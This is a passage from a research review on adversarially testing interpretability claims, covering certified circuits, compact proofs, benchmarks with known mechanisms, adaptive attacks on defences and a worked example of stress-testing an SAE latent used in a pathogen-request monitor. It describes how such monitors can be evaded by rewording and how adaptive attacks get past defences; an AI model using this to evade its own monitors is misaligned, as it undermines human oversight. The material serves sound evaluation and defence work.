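If a subcomponent has one function, changing its weights should change that function and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues found a subcomponent that responds to the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in a smiley. They kept its reading direction v and replaced its writing direction u with one that raises the logit for "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

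The team compared the edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small addition to the weights. LoRA with 10 training examples caused fewer side effects than the hand edit on nearby tokens, but more on the rest of the text. With 947 examples, it did better on both. The comparison is slightly unfair to VPD because the team used the subcomponent to find LoRA's training examples, but they also favored VPD by deliberately choosing a task for which the model seemed to have dedicated subcomponents. The edit shows that they understood this subcomponent well enough to control it, but not that VPD is a better way to edit models.

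### Guarantees when the examples change

Unlike a search, a proof can't miss the worst case within the range of conditions it covers.

*Certified Circuits* addresses changes to the examples researchers use to find a circuit. The method deletes each example with probability p, runs any circuit-discovery algorithm on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component enters the circuit only if the algorithm reliably selects it in more than a fraction τ of runs.

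Suppose p is 0.6, τ is 0.95, and someone replaces one example. The replaced example is missing from 60% of the runs, which therefore give the same result as before. The component's share can fall by at most 0.4, to 0.55, and it keeps its majority. In general, r changes are safe if

pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ

This allows one change for the image classifiers and 59 for one version of the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, where p is 0.99.

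The proof shows only that the majority can't flip. A component whose share fell to 55% would no longer pass the 95% threshold, so a new run could leave it out, although the paper describes the circuit as provably unchanged. The figure of 59 also depends on deleting almost all the prompts. With 100 prompts and p at 0.99, a run uses one prompt on average, and more than a third of random selections would contain no prompts.

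The certified circuits were smaller than ordinary ones and scored higher. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen to fool image classifiers, they were 94% accurate, compared with 60% for ordinary circuits. But the full network was only 7% accurate, so the certified circuits weren't reproducing what it does. The test also used only pictures of the class that each circuit was meant to recognise, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to every picture would have scored 100% on crocodiles.

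### Guarantees over a region of inputs

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, guarantee instead that a circuit and its network agree. They require

‖circuit(z) − network(z)‖ ≤ δ

for every input z within a small distance of the chosen examples. A verification program runs the two side by side and calculates limits on the difference, much as Ladner and Althoff did for SAEs. Another version of the guarantee covers ablation. The circuit has to stay close to the network for all the values that inputs in the region can produce in the ablated parts, so the result doesn't depend on a choice between zero and average values.

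The table shows how often circuits found by an ordinary search, which checks only sampled inputs, stayed within the limit throughout the region. It also shows the average time needed to find a certified circuit.

| Images | Ordinary circuits that passed | Time for a certified circuit |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
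| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (views from a taxiing aircraft) | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

The certified circuits all passed, because the search removed a component only when it could prove the removal safe. They were only slightly larger than the ordinary circuits, which took less than a second to find. But the networks are small, and each region contains only slight changes to the pixels of known images, so it wouldn't include a photograph of the same object from another angle.

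Hadad and colleagues also study how to tell whether a circuit contains unnecessary components. Many searches remove one component at a time and stop when any further removal would harm the circuit's performance. Suppose a circuit combines b, a and a by exclusive-or, so that the two copies of a cancel and the output is b. Removing any one component changes the output, so the search stops, even though removing both copies of a together would leave the output unchanged.

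Hadad and colleagues prove that removing one part at a time is enough to find a circuit with nothing superfluous, provided that adding parts never breaks a faithful circuit. VPD tries to achieve this last property by training. Certifying both inputs and ablations ensures it if every mixture of activations from different inputs is one that some input can produce. Real networks may often violate this condition, since two normal activations can combine into an abnormal one, as Grant and colleagues showed. There can also be more than one circuit with nothing superfluous, and in Hadad and colleagues' toy example, two such circuits have no parts in common.

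### Proofs that depend on understanding

If a task is small enough, researchers can prove claims about a model's behavior on every possible input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Their explanation is that the model's single attention head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4.

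They turned this explanation into programs that calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy. Each program uses the explanation where it applies and assumes the most harmful values for everything else, which amounts to a worst-case ablation of the unexplained parts.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 99.92% | 141 trillion |
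| Analyse the paths through the model separately | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use the whole explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |

Running a model on every input gives the best guarantee without any understanding of the model, so a strong guarantee is evidence for an explanation only if the calculation is short. For this reason, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses compact proofs to measure both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation. If the explanation is incorrect, the guarantee still holds but is weak. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues used the same approach to compare explanations of networks that combine permutations.

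The main obstacle is that small errors add up. The attention scores in these models depend on a product of four matrices, and replacing the whole product with a simpler matrix causes only a small error. But if the proof simplifies each matrix separately and assumes the errors combine in the worst way, the bound on the total error becomes orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee is too loose to be useful.

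In practice such errors mostly cancel, but Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation for this. A correct explanation may therefore score poorly under worst-case reasoning, and the problem will probably get worse as networks get deeper. They suggest estimating what typically happens instead, which would give up the guarantee.

### Requirements for the steps in between

These proofs concern a model's outputs or which parts belong to a circuit. They don't establish that a filter in a certified circuit detects wheels, or that a neuron represents the idea its label names. Palumbo and colleagues proposed axioms in 2025 that come closer to this, using ideas from abstract interpretation, a technique for analysing computer programs. Their axioms require an explanation to match the network at each step as well as at the end. If α translates activations into the explanation's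 terms, then for nearly all inputs

α(layer(h)) = step(α(h))

Running a layer and then translating its output into the explanation's terms should give the same result as translating the layer's input and then applying the explanation's step. Replacing the layer with that step should also leave the network's output unchanged. An explanation that reaches the right answer by the wrong steps should fail these checks.

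Palumbo and colleagues tested the axioms on small transformers, including one that solves a type of logic puzzle. The axioms allow a small share of exceptions, so an explanation can satisfy them and still fail on rare inputs. The axioms also depend on keeping α simple. Sutter and colleagues' proof implies that a complicated α could itself perform the computation attributed to the network.

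## What the cases share and why such tests are rare

The seven cases cover claims ranging from the label on one neuron to an auditor's conclusion about a whole model. The table shows what the testers changed in each case, what failed and what held up.

| Claim | Kind of test | What varied | What failed | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A unit stands for a concept | Input, rival explanation (null controls), model | Text collections, network weights, networks built to mislead | General labels, label scores as evidence of learning, visualisations as proof | Steady trends for some words, abstract latents in trained models |
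| A model passes on the order of names along one direction | Rival explanation (null control) | Part of the direction patched, the layer's weights | The direction in the MLP | The direction in the residual stream |
| A circuit reproduces the model's answers | Input | Prompts, replacement activations | The IOI and docstring circuits on their worst prompts | Most of the greater-than circuit's behaviour |
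| A network uses this algorithm or circuit | Rival explanation | Explanations, discovery settings, types of ablation | Two accounts of a small network, many rankings of circuits | Descriptions of individual neurons |
| An SAE describes similar texts similarly | Input | One token | Lists of the most active latents | The strongest latents under ordinary synonyms |
| Interpretability tools help auditors find hidden objectives | Model | The objective, how researchers planted it | Every tool on the models hardest to audit | A natural language autoencoder in one audit |
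| Unimportant parts are removable in any combination | Ablation | Combinations of parts removed | VPD's decomposition under a long search | The same decomposition under a short search, proofs for small networks |

Part of the original finding survived in every case. The claims that failed were usually too general or treated one explanation as the only one, and a narrower version often held up. For example, neuron 221 in BERT does respond to questions about the meaning of songs, as long as the text comes from Quora.

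The tests weakened claims in two ways. Searches for inputs or ablations where a claim fails find exceptions, which refute a claim about all cases but may hardly affect a claim about most cases. Null controls and rival explanations can show that the evidence would look the same even if the claim were false. For example, guided backpropagation produced convincing saliency maps for networks with random weights. Such results weaken a claim even for ordinary inputs, and researchers can get them without searching for unusual ones.

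Most of the searches were also fairly mild. The tests of VPD suggest that longer ones would probably have found worse failures.

### How rare the tests are

Nobody appears to have counted how often interpretability papers include adversarial tests. Two papers from 2026 count related things, and both need careful reading.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, checked whether ten well-known papers tested the assumptions behind their causal claims. They found partial tests in three papers and none in the other seven. Their audit can't serve as a count of adversarial tests, because they chose the papers by hand and one person did the scoring. They also put the IOI paper among the seven, although Wang and colleagues had searched for sets of heads that would show their circuit to be incomplete, and reported that the circuit failed this test.

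A follow-up on 30 papers found none with a section on such assumptions, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section wouldn't appear.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. They sorted both claims and methods into three levels: observation, intervention, and what would have happened otherwise. They judged that 53.5% of the claims could be read as stronger than the method allowed. A language model did the main scoring, and seven models that repeated it with a fixed prompt gave figures from 34.4% to 65.6%. Joshi and colleagues warn that the figure measures wording and doesn't show that the findings are unreliable.

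In their data, none of the scored claims rested on top-level evidence, a result they don't emphasise. Observation supported 36 of the claims and intervention supported 150. The top level includes causal scrubbing, tests of whether a component is necessary, and proofs that an explanation is unique. These overlap only partly with adversarial tests, and a paper may contain a harder test that none of the scored claims relied on. Still, the lack of top-level evidence is probably the best available sign that demanding tests are uncommon.

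Researchers have themselves described gaps in how the field tests and reports its findings. After a research placement in summer 2023, Dana wrote that the robustness of prominent findings "was not completely evaluated" and that the field had no shared method for building trust in its interpretations. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) warns that papers often present "minimal circuit stories", accounts in which a few components carry out a task, and that these can mislead if key checks are missing. Barez and colleagues write that researchers often report carefully selected examples and leave out failures and simple baselines.

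### A framework built on averages

In response, Barez and colleagues propose that researchers evaluate every method on five dimensions:

- Attribution faithfulness: whether a component's importance score matches the effect of changing it.
- Completeness: how much of the behaviour the identified components explain.
- Stability: whether the result holds across random seeds, settings and paraphrases.
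- Causal validity: whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour.
- Human interpretability: whether people can predict or repair the model better with the explanation than without it.

Adversarial testing is not one of the five, and nearly all the suggested scores are averages. For paraphrases, the score for each prompt is

consistency = 1 − (variance of the effect) ÷ (average squared effect)

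where the effect is how much performance drops when the tester ablates the components. Suppose ablating a circuit lowers performance by 1 on 99 paraphrases but raises it by 1 on the last. The consistency is still 0.96, although the circuit works against the right answer on one wording. The proposed measure of coverage would miss this too. It counts the share of prompts on which the effect is large in either direction, so the exception would count as covered.

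One score does use extremes, but it only measures the gap between a method's best and worst results across the settings the researcher chose to try. The framework also recommends comparing results with random components and discussing failure cases. Both are useful, but neither requires anyone to search for failures.

Barez and colleagues recommend adversarial tests elsewhere, mostly to protect tools already in use. For example, they suggest planting misleading activation patterns to see whether an automated labelling system accepts them, and testing monitors on inputs designed to make them fail. The same tests could help researchers decide whether an explanation is correct before anyone builds a tool on it.

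### Why researchers seldom run them

The most basic obstacle is the lack of ground truth. Nobody knows the true mechanism of a large language model, so a tester usually can't compare an explanation with the right answer. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, describe the same problem in explainable AI, the wider field that includes saliency maps. They argue that without ground truth, researchers define the properties their own method optimises and then judge rival methods by them, which turns benchmarks into "advertisement space". Several of the clearest results above came from small networks or planted objectives, where testers knew more of the truth. But a null control needs only a network that has learned nothing, so the lack of ground truth can't explain why researchers often skip null controls.

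Vague claims are also hard to refute. Finding a different circuit for a task refutes a paper's claim about "the circuit" only if "the" means that there is just one. "Encodes" may mean that a probe can find some information in a model, or that the model uses it. Joshi and colleagues' scoring guide puts "encodes" at the strongest level, while their checklist for researchers puts it at the weakest. In Lin and Liu's follow-up, two coders agreed only 57% of the time on whether an abstract disclosed its assumptions.

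Testing even a precise claim requires an agreed threat model, and the disputes in these cases suggest that the field doesn't have one. Researchers could reasonably disagree about whether the IOI circuit should tolerate a change of place and object, or whether inserting "Mesozoic" is a small edit to a sentence about a stabbing. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness their own decomposition should have. The evidence that such disagreements discourage testing is indirect, since nobody seems to have asked researchers whether they do.

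Averages give each method one number, which makes methods easy to rank. A worst case depends on how long someone searched for it, so two worst cases are comparable only if the searches were equally thorough. This is probably one reason averages remain the standard, although researchers could report both.

The resources required are an obstacle for some tests. Barez and colleagues say that even evaluating their five dimensions could take too many resources for large studies, and that training one type of transcoder on a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of GPU-hours. An adversarial search would require still more. But checking a label on a second collection of text takes very little compute, and many of the tests described above used GPT-2 small. Limited resources therefore explain the lack of tests on the largest models better than they explain why such tests are rare in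 general.

The evidence on publication incentives is mostly testimony. Freiesleben and König describe a typical paper that shows pictures matching the reader's expectations, then reports that its method outperforms others on a benchmark its authors invented. They deliberately name no examples. Critical work does get published. For example, Makelov and colleagues' paper appeared at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. People with a stake in a method have also tested it harshly, as Karvonen and colleagues did with activation oracles.

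More specifically, adversarial tests may be rare because researchers treat testing as a separate project. Of Lin and Liu's ten papers, only two clearly distinguished a good score from evidence for the proposed mechanism, and both were mainly critiques of existing methods. If most researchers leave such questions to a later critique, a claim may influence other work for a year or more before anyone tests it properly.

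### Fragile explanations and fragile models

A failed test can also be hard to interpret, because the fault may lie in the explanation or in the model. Researchers faced this problem years earlier with saliency maps. *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) describes an attack by Ghorbani and colleagues, who changed images too slightly for a person to notice. The network gave the same label, but the map now highlighted parts of the image that a person would consider irrelevant. The attack worked on plain gradients and on two more elaborate methods.

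A network with two pixels shows how this can happen. Let its score be

S = max(x₁, x₂)

For the image (1.01, 1.00), the gradient is (1, 0), so the map marks only the first pixel. For (1.00, 1.01), the gradient is (0, 1), so the map marks only the second. The score is 1.01 for both images. Both maps correctly show how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the score. They are misleading only if read as evidence that the network ignores the other pixel.

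Researchers can look for the source of the fragility by keeping the explanation method the same and changing the network. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) reports that networks that resist adversarial inputs have clearer maps. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) describes a change to training that made gradient maps much harder to manipulate, with little effect on the network's accuracy. Since the explanation method stayed the same, at least some of the fragility came from the network. The clearer maps in the first paper are weaker evidence, because "clearer" partly means that the object's outline is visible, and an edge detector can produce an outline without a trained network.

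*Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) blames the method instead. Its evidence is that the maps differed noticeably between networks trained identically except for the random seed. But such networks may rely on different pixels, in which case their maps should differ.

SAEs raise the same difficulty, since changing a word can affect both the model and the SAE's description of it. Failures are therefore less rewarding to find, because defenders of the explanation can always attribute them to the model.

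### Objections to adversarial testing

Freiesleben and König reject the idea that tricking an explanation method shows the method to be wrong. They have in mind attacks such as those on SHAP and LIME, two popular methods that score how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. Other researchers have made these methods give almost any explanation they wanted. Freiesleben and König argue that a simple explanation of a complicated model must leave things out. In their view, a method correctly describes one aspect of the model, and someone who needs another aspect should use another method. They doubt that anyone could fool every technique at once.

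The objection is right about the calculation itself. A gradient is still the gradient after an attack, just as an SAE latent's activation is a fact about the SAE even if its label is wrong. But the objection doesn't protect the conclusions people draw, such as "the network recognised the bird by its beak". Freiesleben and König largely accept this, since they say the attacks show that explanations are very hard to interpret and that researchers may need more varied evidence. They also hope that some technique will escape the attack, but that would help only people who use several techniques.

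Not all the failures are contrived, either. Ghorbani and colleagues changed only the images, not the network, and people couldn't see the changes. Guided backpropagation failed its null control on ordinary photographs, with no attempt to deceive anyone.

Freiesleben and König have a stronger argument about which inputs to test. They think explanations based on inputs unlike the training data are little help in understanding the cases most users care about, because models behave unpredictably on such inputs. This is a good reason to ignore gibberish prompts when testing an explanation of how GPT-2 small handles ordinary sentences. They make an exception for debugging and robustness checks, and this exception often covers safety work because attackers deliberately choose unusual inputs.

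Pragmatists object that usefulness on real tasks is a better test than resistance to attack. Nanda and colleagues advise researchers to choose tasks where success would change their minds about progress towards the final goal. If steering reliably reduces flattery in the conversations a company cares about, the company may not need to know whether its explanation of the steering direction would hold up under adversarial testing.

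Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a chosen task is informative only if explanations that fail on the real goal would also fail on that task. They cite model edits that stop working when someone rephrases the prompt, and probes that fail on new kinds of data. They accept that unexplained success may be enough for exploration, but argue that it is not enough for safety-critical uses.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the result that turned Nanda and colleagues away from SAEs came from comparing them with linear probes on unfamiliar inputs, which is close to a test against a rival. Usefulness is the better test when people can check the outcome directly and the inputs in use resemble the test inputs. It is less reliable for a monitor that detects harmful requests, because users will look for requests it misses.

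The last objection is that many scientific claims are not meant to hold in the worst case. "Smoking causes cancer" is true even though many smokers never get cancer, and a description of what an attention head usually does can be equally useful. It would be unfair to hold a paper to a worst-case standard that it never claimed to meet.

The objection is correct about searches for exceptions when a claim is about typical behaviour and the researchers say so. They may not say so often. Among the 99 claims that Joshi and colleagues scored as too strongly worded, the annotators noted an explicit hedge for only three. The objection does not justify skipping null controls or rival explanations, because a claim about what a head usually does still needs evidence that would look different if the head usually did something else.

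The objection fails completely for claims that a mechanism is absent. The claim that a model has no mechanism for deceiving its users, for example, covers every input the model might receive, including inputs designed to trigger deception.

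## What a programme of adversarial testing would need

Researchers have built many of the tools for routine adversarial testing, including networks with known mechanisms and methods for finding worst-case inputs. They built most of these tools separately, and often for other purposes. They have made less progress in agreeing on what counts as a failure and who should look for one.

### Claims that can fail

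Testers need to know what a claim covers before they can attack it. Lin and Liu propose that researchers who make a causal claim should state in the abstract that it is causal, name the strategy behind it, list its assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions were false. They borrow the idea from econometrics, where the same practice gave critics specific assumptions to attack, though it didn't end disputes about cause and effect.

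One assumption behind patching is that the patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway. Patching the MLP direction that seemed to carry the order of names in GPT-2 small probably violates it. Researchers who had to write this assumption down would have had a reason to check it.

An adversarial tester also needs a threat model and a stated limit on errors, and that limit can decide the result. In Zhang and colleagues' test of the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), the circuit agreed with the model on about 98.8% of prompts overall, so a claim of 98% agreement would pass but a claim of 99% would fail. Overall agreement doesn't show how badly the circuit does on prompts the model gets wrong, so those prompts need their own limit.

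### Networks with known mechanisms

To check whether a test distinguishes true explanations from false ones, researchers need networks whose mechanisms they already know. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One of its programs computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". In the compiled network, an MLP marks each token with 1 if it is "x" and 0 if it isn't, and an attention head averages the marks. On "x a c x", the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

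These networks are unrealistically tidy. Each variable has its own dimensions, most of the weights are zero, and nothing is in superposition unless the network is compressed afterwards. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained more natural-looking networks to follow known programs. They assigned each step of a program to a part of the network. During training, they replaced a step's value in the program, and the matching activations in the network, with those from another input, and penalised any difference between the two outputs.

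This isn't enough by itself, because the unassigned parts can still affect the output. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2. The assigned part might do so correctly while two unassigned parts add x and −x. Every swap in the assigned part gives the right result, but the network isn't following the program alone. Gupta and colleagues added a third term to the training loss to prevent this:

loss = errors in normal use + errors after swapping assigned parts + w × (errors after swapping unassigned parts)

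where w sets the weight of the new term. They produced 86 small networks, most of which took between one and eight hours to train on a single GPU.

Such networks can settle previously unclear comparisons between methods. On 16 of them, the circuit-discovery method ACDC clearly beat its rival subnetwork probing, although an earlier evaluation had found little difference. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on such small networks will also fail on large ones. But they also found that their training left the networks with very small gradients. This could explain why some gradient-based methods did badly, and those methods might not fail in the same way on naturally trained networks.

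Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, provide a more direct check. Their benchmark covers four tasks on ordinary language models and includes one network trained to have a known IOI circuit. On the ordinary models they measure

distance = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

where f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that a method finds when it may keep a share k of the connections. A perfect method would score 0. On the network with the known circuit, they measure the probability that a true connection ranks above a false one.

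| Method | True connections ranked above false ones (higher is better) | Distance on IOI in GPT-2 small (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Patching every connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG (two versions) | 0.71 and 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |

Information flow routes, a method that uses no interventions, did about as well as EAP on the known circuit but far worse on GPT-2 small. Patching every connection did worse than random on the known circuit and best on GPT-2 small. These results cover only one known circuit, and Mueller and colleagues tested patching on fewer examples because it is slow. The two columns also measure different things, so the ranking on GPT-2 small could be the misleading one. Still, the best method on a network with a known mechanism may not be the best on a natural model.

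General warnings seem to carry over between the two kinds of model better than rankings of methods do. Geng and colleagues found that faithfulness scores computed with resampling misranked 4.4–7.8% of pairs of edited circuits in ordinary language models and 0.7–16.3% in ten InterpBench networks. In one of these networks, the score always ranked the true circuit above the edited ones, but under zero ablation it misranked 18.2% of pairs of edited circuits. So a score that ranks the true circuit first may still misrank the candidates when the true circuit isn't among them, as is usual in research.

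MIB has two features that an adversarial benchmark should copy. It includes simple baselines, which showed that SAE latents were no better than neurons for locating the concepts a model uses. It also has a private test set, with new names and objects for IOI, so that researchers can't tune their methods to it. But its scores are averages, and its track for locating concepts leaves out every prompt that the model gets wrong. Adding a private set of hard prompts would help.

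### Attackers who adapt to the method

Research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier, has a long record of claims that passed weak tests and failed stronger ones. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading conference. Seven made the gradient useless to attackers without removing the underlying weakness. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partially, under the threat model in each original paper.

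For example, suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before classifying an image. A tiny change to a pixel of 0.52 still gives 0.5, so the gradient is zero and a search that follows it goes nowhere. A larger change would get through. Athalye and colleagues ran such defences normally but calculated the gradient as though the extra step did nothing:

gradient of f(g(x)) ≈ gradient of f at the point g(x)

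where g is the rounding and f is the classifier.

Attacks on SAE labels face the same problem. When a latent is inactive, its ReLU outputs zero and has zero gradient, so a gradient-based search for texts that activate it has no gradient to follow. The tester should use the value before the ReLU instead. TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest activations, may be even harder to attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke a defence that also kept only the k largest activations in each layer, a design chosen because it disrupts gradients.

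Athalye and colleagues also list signs that an attack is too weak, and at least two apply directly to interpretability. The search is faulty if random word changes silence a latent on texts where the search fails, or if the search can't silence the latent even when allowed to rewrite the whole text. But an attack can be weak without showing any of the listed signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warned that researchers had begun to treat the list as a conclusive test.

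By 2020, nearly all new defences came with tests designed to be adaptive, compared with almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues nevertheless broke all thirteen defences they selected. Researchers had often tested their defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting the attack to the new defence. The successful attacks were simpler than the failed ones and used well-known tools, but no single strategy would have worked on every defence. A standard set of attacks on SAE labels or circuits would therefore be a good start, but someone would still have to study each method to find its particular weakness.

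*A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) reports that the guidelines that came out of this work greatly reduced the number of weak defences that gained attention. But *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks still get past newer defences for language models.

Interpretability poses an extra difficulty because an edit may change a text's meaning so that a latent should no longer activate. Testers therefore need people, or a separate model, to check that each edited text is still within the claim's scope. For small networks, formal guarantees can sometimes replace the search for counterexamples.

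### Separating a fragile explanation from a fragile model

When an edit to the text stops a latent from activating, the tester should also record whether the model still treats the text as an example of the concept.

| | Latent stays active | Latent goes silent |
|---|---|---|
| Model still treats the text as an example | The claim holds for this text | The explanation is probably at fault |
| Model no longer does | The latent doesn't track what the model does | The latent may be right and the model fragile |

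The model's answer and a linear probe on the raw activations are both sources of evidence for the rows. For a fair comparison, the tester should attack the probe as hard as they attack the latent. Running the same texts through a sparse autoencoder trained from a different random seed would show whether the fault is specific to one autoencoder. Researchers have used most of these controls separately, but there is no standard set.

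### Independent testers and shared records

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, by Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, proposes a public platform where researchers would post replications, negative results and criticisms too small for a paper. Users would link each claim to the evidence and assumptions it depends on, so that a failed assumption would cast doubt on every claim that relied on it. Such results already exist but are hard to find. For example, a researcher tested the IOI explanation with causal scrubbing and found that it recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference, but reported this in a blog comment.

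Lan and colleagues haven't built the platform, and they accept that it would be of little use without active members. They have built a small checklist tool that uses a language model to mark whether an explanation of a circuit gives evidence on points such as necessity, null baselines and stability across random seeds. In their example, a toy explanation of the IOI task passed eight of ten checks, failing those on random seeds and on how the search handled ties.

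The tool could help reviewers notice missing tests, but it reads only the written explanation and doesn't rerun anything. None of its checks requires a search for the worst case. Lan and colleagues warn against treating a passed checklist as proof of quality, and Popovic and colleagues had already seen this problem in practice.

In their imagined audit of a medical model, the researchers judge each component by how much it raises the probability of the word "urgent". That probability can rise even when the model favours "urgent" over "non-urgent" no more than before. Suppose the logits are 1 for "urgent", 1 for "non-urgent" and 3 for an irrelevant word. A patch that lowers the irrelevant word's logit to 0 raises the probability of "urgent" from 11% to 42%. The auditors therefore recommend repeating the study with a better score, chosen in advance.

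Before the test, the researcher should preregister the claim and the pass mark, and the tester should preregister the number of attempts. Otherwise the researcher can narrow the claim after a failure, and nobody can tell whether a claim passed because the explanation is good or because the tester made few attempts.

### Agents that make and break claims

AI agents could do much of this work, but it is hard to tell how well they do it. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, asked an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain the components of six published circuits. The agent designed its own experiments and made about 14 tool calls per component. Its explanations often matched the published ones, but it did no better overall than the same model given a fixed set of results in a single prompt.

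Agreement with published work was also a poor standard. Opus 4.1 had memorised the IOI circuit, including the individual heads, and could guess the outline of at least one other circuit. Some of the published labels were also doubtful. One head in Pythia-160M was labelled a "previous-token head", but it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

To test whether the agent relied on its experiments, Haklay and colleagues mixed the results with shuffled ones. Accuracy fell sharply only when shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture. Memory alone therefore can't explain the agent's accuracy, but at lower levels of shuffling the agent may have remembered the answer or worked it out from the real results in the mixture.

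They also propose a test that needs no human labels. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. They use this to score how well an agent's groups of heads fit together, on a scale from −1 to 1. For IOI in GPT-2 small, random groups scored −0.28, the agent's groups averaged 0.03 and the published groups scored 0.21. The test is useful for comparing groupings, but it can't show whether a description is true, since an agent could group the heads correctly and mislabel every group.

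Agents are probably easier to trust as critics than as explainers. If an agent proposes a sentence on which a circuit and its model disagree, anyone can check by running both, whether or not the agent has memorised the paper. The agent might still submit sentences outside the claim's scope, so someone has to review them. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks couldn't be automated, but language models couldn't plan and run experiments then, so the claim is worth testing again.

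### One claim from start to finish

Suppose a company wants to use an SAE latent labelled "requests about pathogens" in a monitor. The numbers in this example are invented.

The team first writes down its claim that the latent's activation exceeds 2.0 on at least one token in 95% of English requests about disease-causing microbes, and in no more than 1% of other requests. It also claims that the model uses the latent when it answers. Under the threat model, an outside tester has full access to the model and may reword a request in any way that preserves its meaning, with up to 500 attempts per request. Three biologists judge whether the meaning has changed. Both sides register the pass marks in advance.

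For the null control, the tester trains an SAE on a copy of the model with random weights and picks the latent that best separates pathogen requests from others. A large dictionary may well contain a latent that responds to "virus". The chosen latent flags 61% of pathogen requests under the same limit on false alarms. A simple word list flags 78%, so 78% is the baseline to beat.

The tester then has people paraphrase 1,000 requests, such as one about how measles spreads, and the latent is active on 930 of the paraphrases. With a sample this large, the true rate is almost certainly above 90%. Requests about computer viruses are a harder test, and the latent is wrongly active on 22% of them.

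In the worst-case search, the tester starts with 200 requests that activate the latent and looks for rewordings that don't. The search succeeds on 140. The biologists reject 16 of these because the meaning changed, which leaves 124, or 62% of the requests. With the same number of random rewordings, the tester deactivates the latent on only 15% of requests. When the tester may change the text without limit, the search always succeeds, so the search isn't obviously broken.

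The model still gives a relevant answer to 118 of the 124 reworded requests, and a probe on its activations still detects the topic in 105. The latent is therefore at fault in most of these failures. Finally, the tester removes the latent's contribution from the activations, which changes the substance of 4% of answers, compared with 3% for random latents of similar strength.

| Test | Pass mark | Invented result | Outcome |
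|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen requests flagged | at least 95% | 97% | pass |
| Other requests flagged | at most 1% | 0.6% | pass |
| Lead over the best simple alternative | at least 10 points | 19 points | pass |
| Paraphrases flagged | at least 90% | 93% | pass |
| Computer-virus requests flagged | at most 5% | 22% | fail |
| Requests silenced by the search | at most 10% | 62% | fail |
| Answers changed by ablation, beyond random latents | at least 20 points | 1 point | fail |

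The tester's report should replace the original label with the narrower claim that the latent detects ordinary requests about pathogens well but also activates on requests about computer viruses. It should add that there is no good evidence that the model uses the latent, and that someone with full access can usually evade it within 500 attempts. The company could still use the latent to estimate how often users ask about pathogens, but shouldn't rely on it alone to stop people who are trying to avoid detection. The report should also give the number of attempts and the rejected rewordings, so that a later tester can search for longer.

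### Cost, funding and disclosure

In this example, the search and its random control take 200,000 short runs of the model. The biologists would need about seven hours in total if each judgement took a minute. That much work is feasible for one important latent but not for each of the more than 100,000 latents in a large dictionary. Some methods also become impractical on large models, as Mueller and colleagues found with patching every connection.

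Null controls and simple baselines should come first, because they need few resources and can make further tests unnecessary. Worst-case searches make most sense for claims that support a decision to release a model, monitors that users have reason to evade, and findings that many other papers depend on. Blind audits are a better use of effort when the claim concerns a whole investigation rather than one latent or circuit.

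It is less clear who would do the work. Lan and colleagues point out that researchers get little credit for checking each other's results, and suggest public portfolios of reviews and replications as a reward. They also mention Second Look Research, a group that aims to replicate work in interpretability and AI safety. Funding for related projects is currently piecemeal. InterpBench had grants from AI Safety Support and the Long-Term Future Fund, while Haklay and colleagues' funders include the European Union, the US defence research agency DARPA and the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Developers have money and access to their own models, but testers who depend on a developer for both may hesitate to report failures. Outside funders could reserve part of each large interpretability grant for a tester the recipients don't choose.

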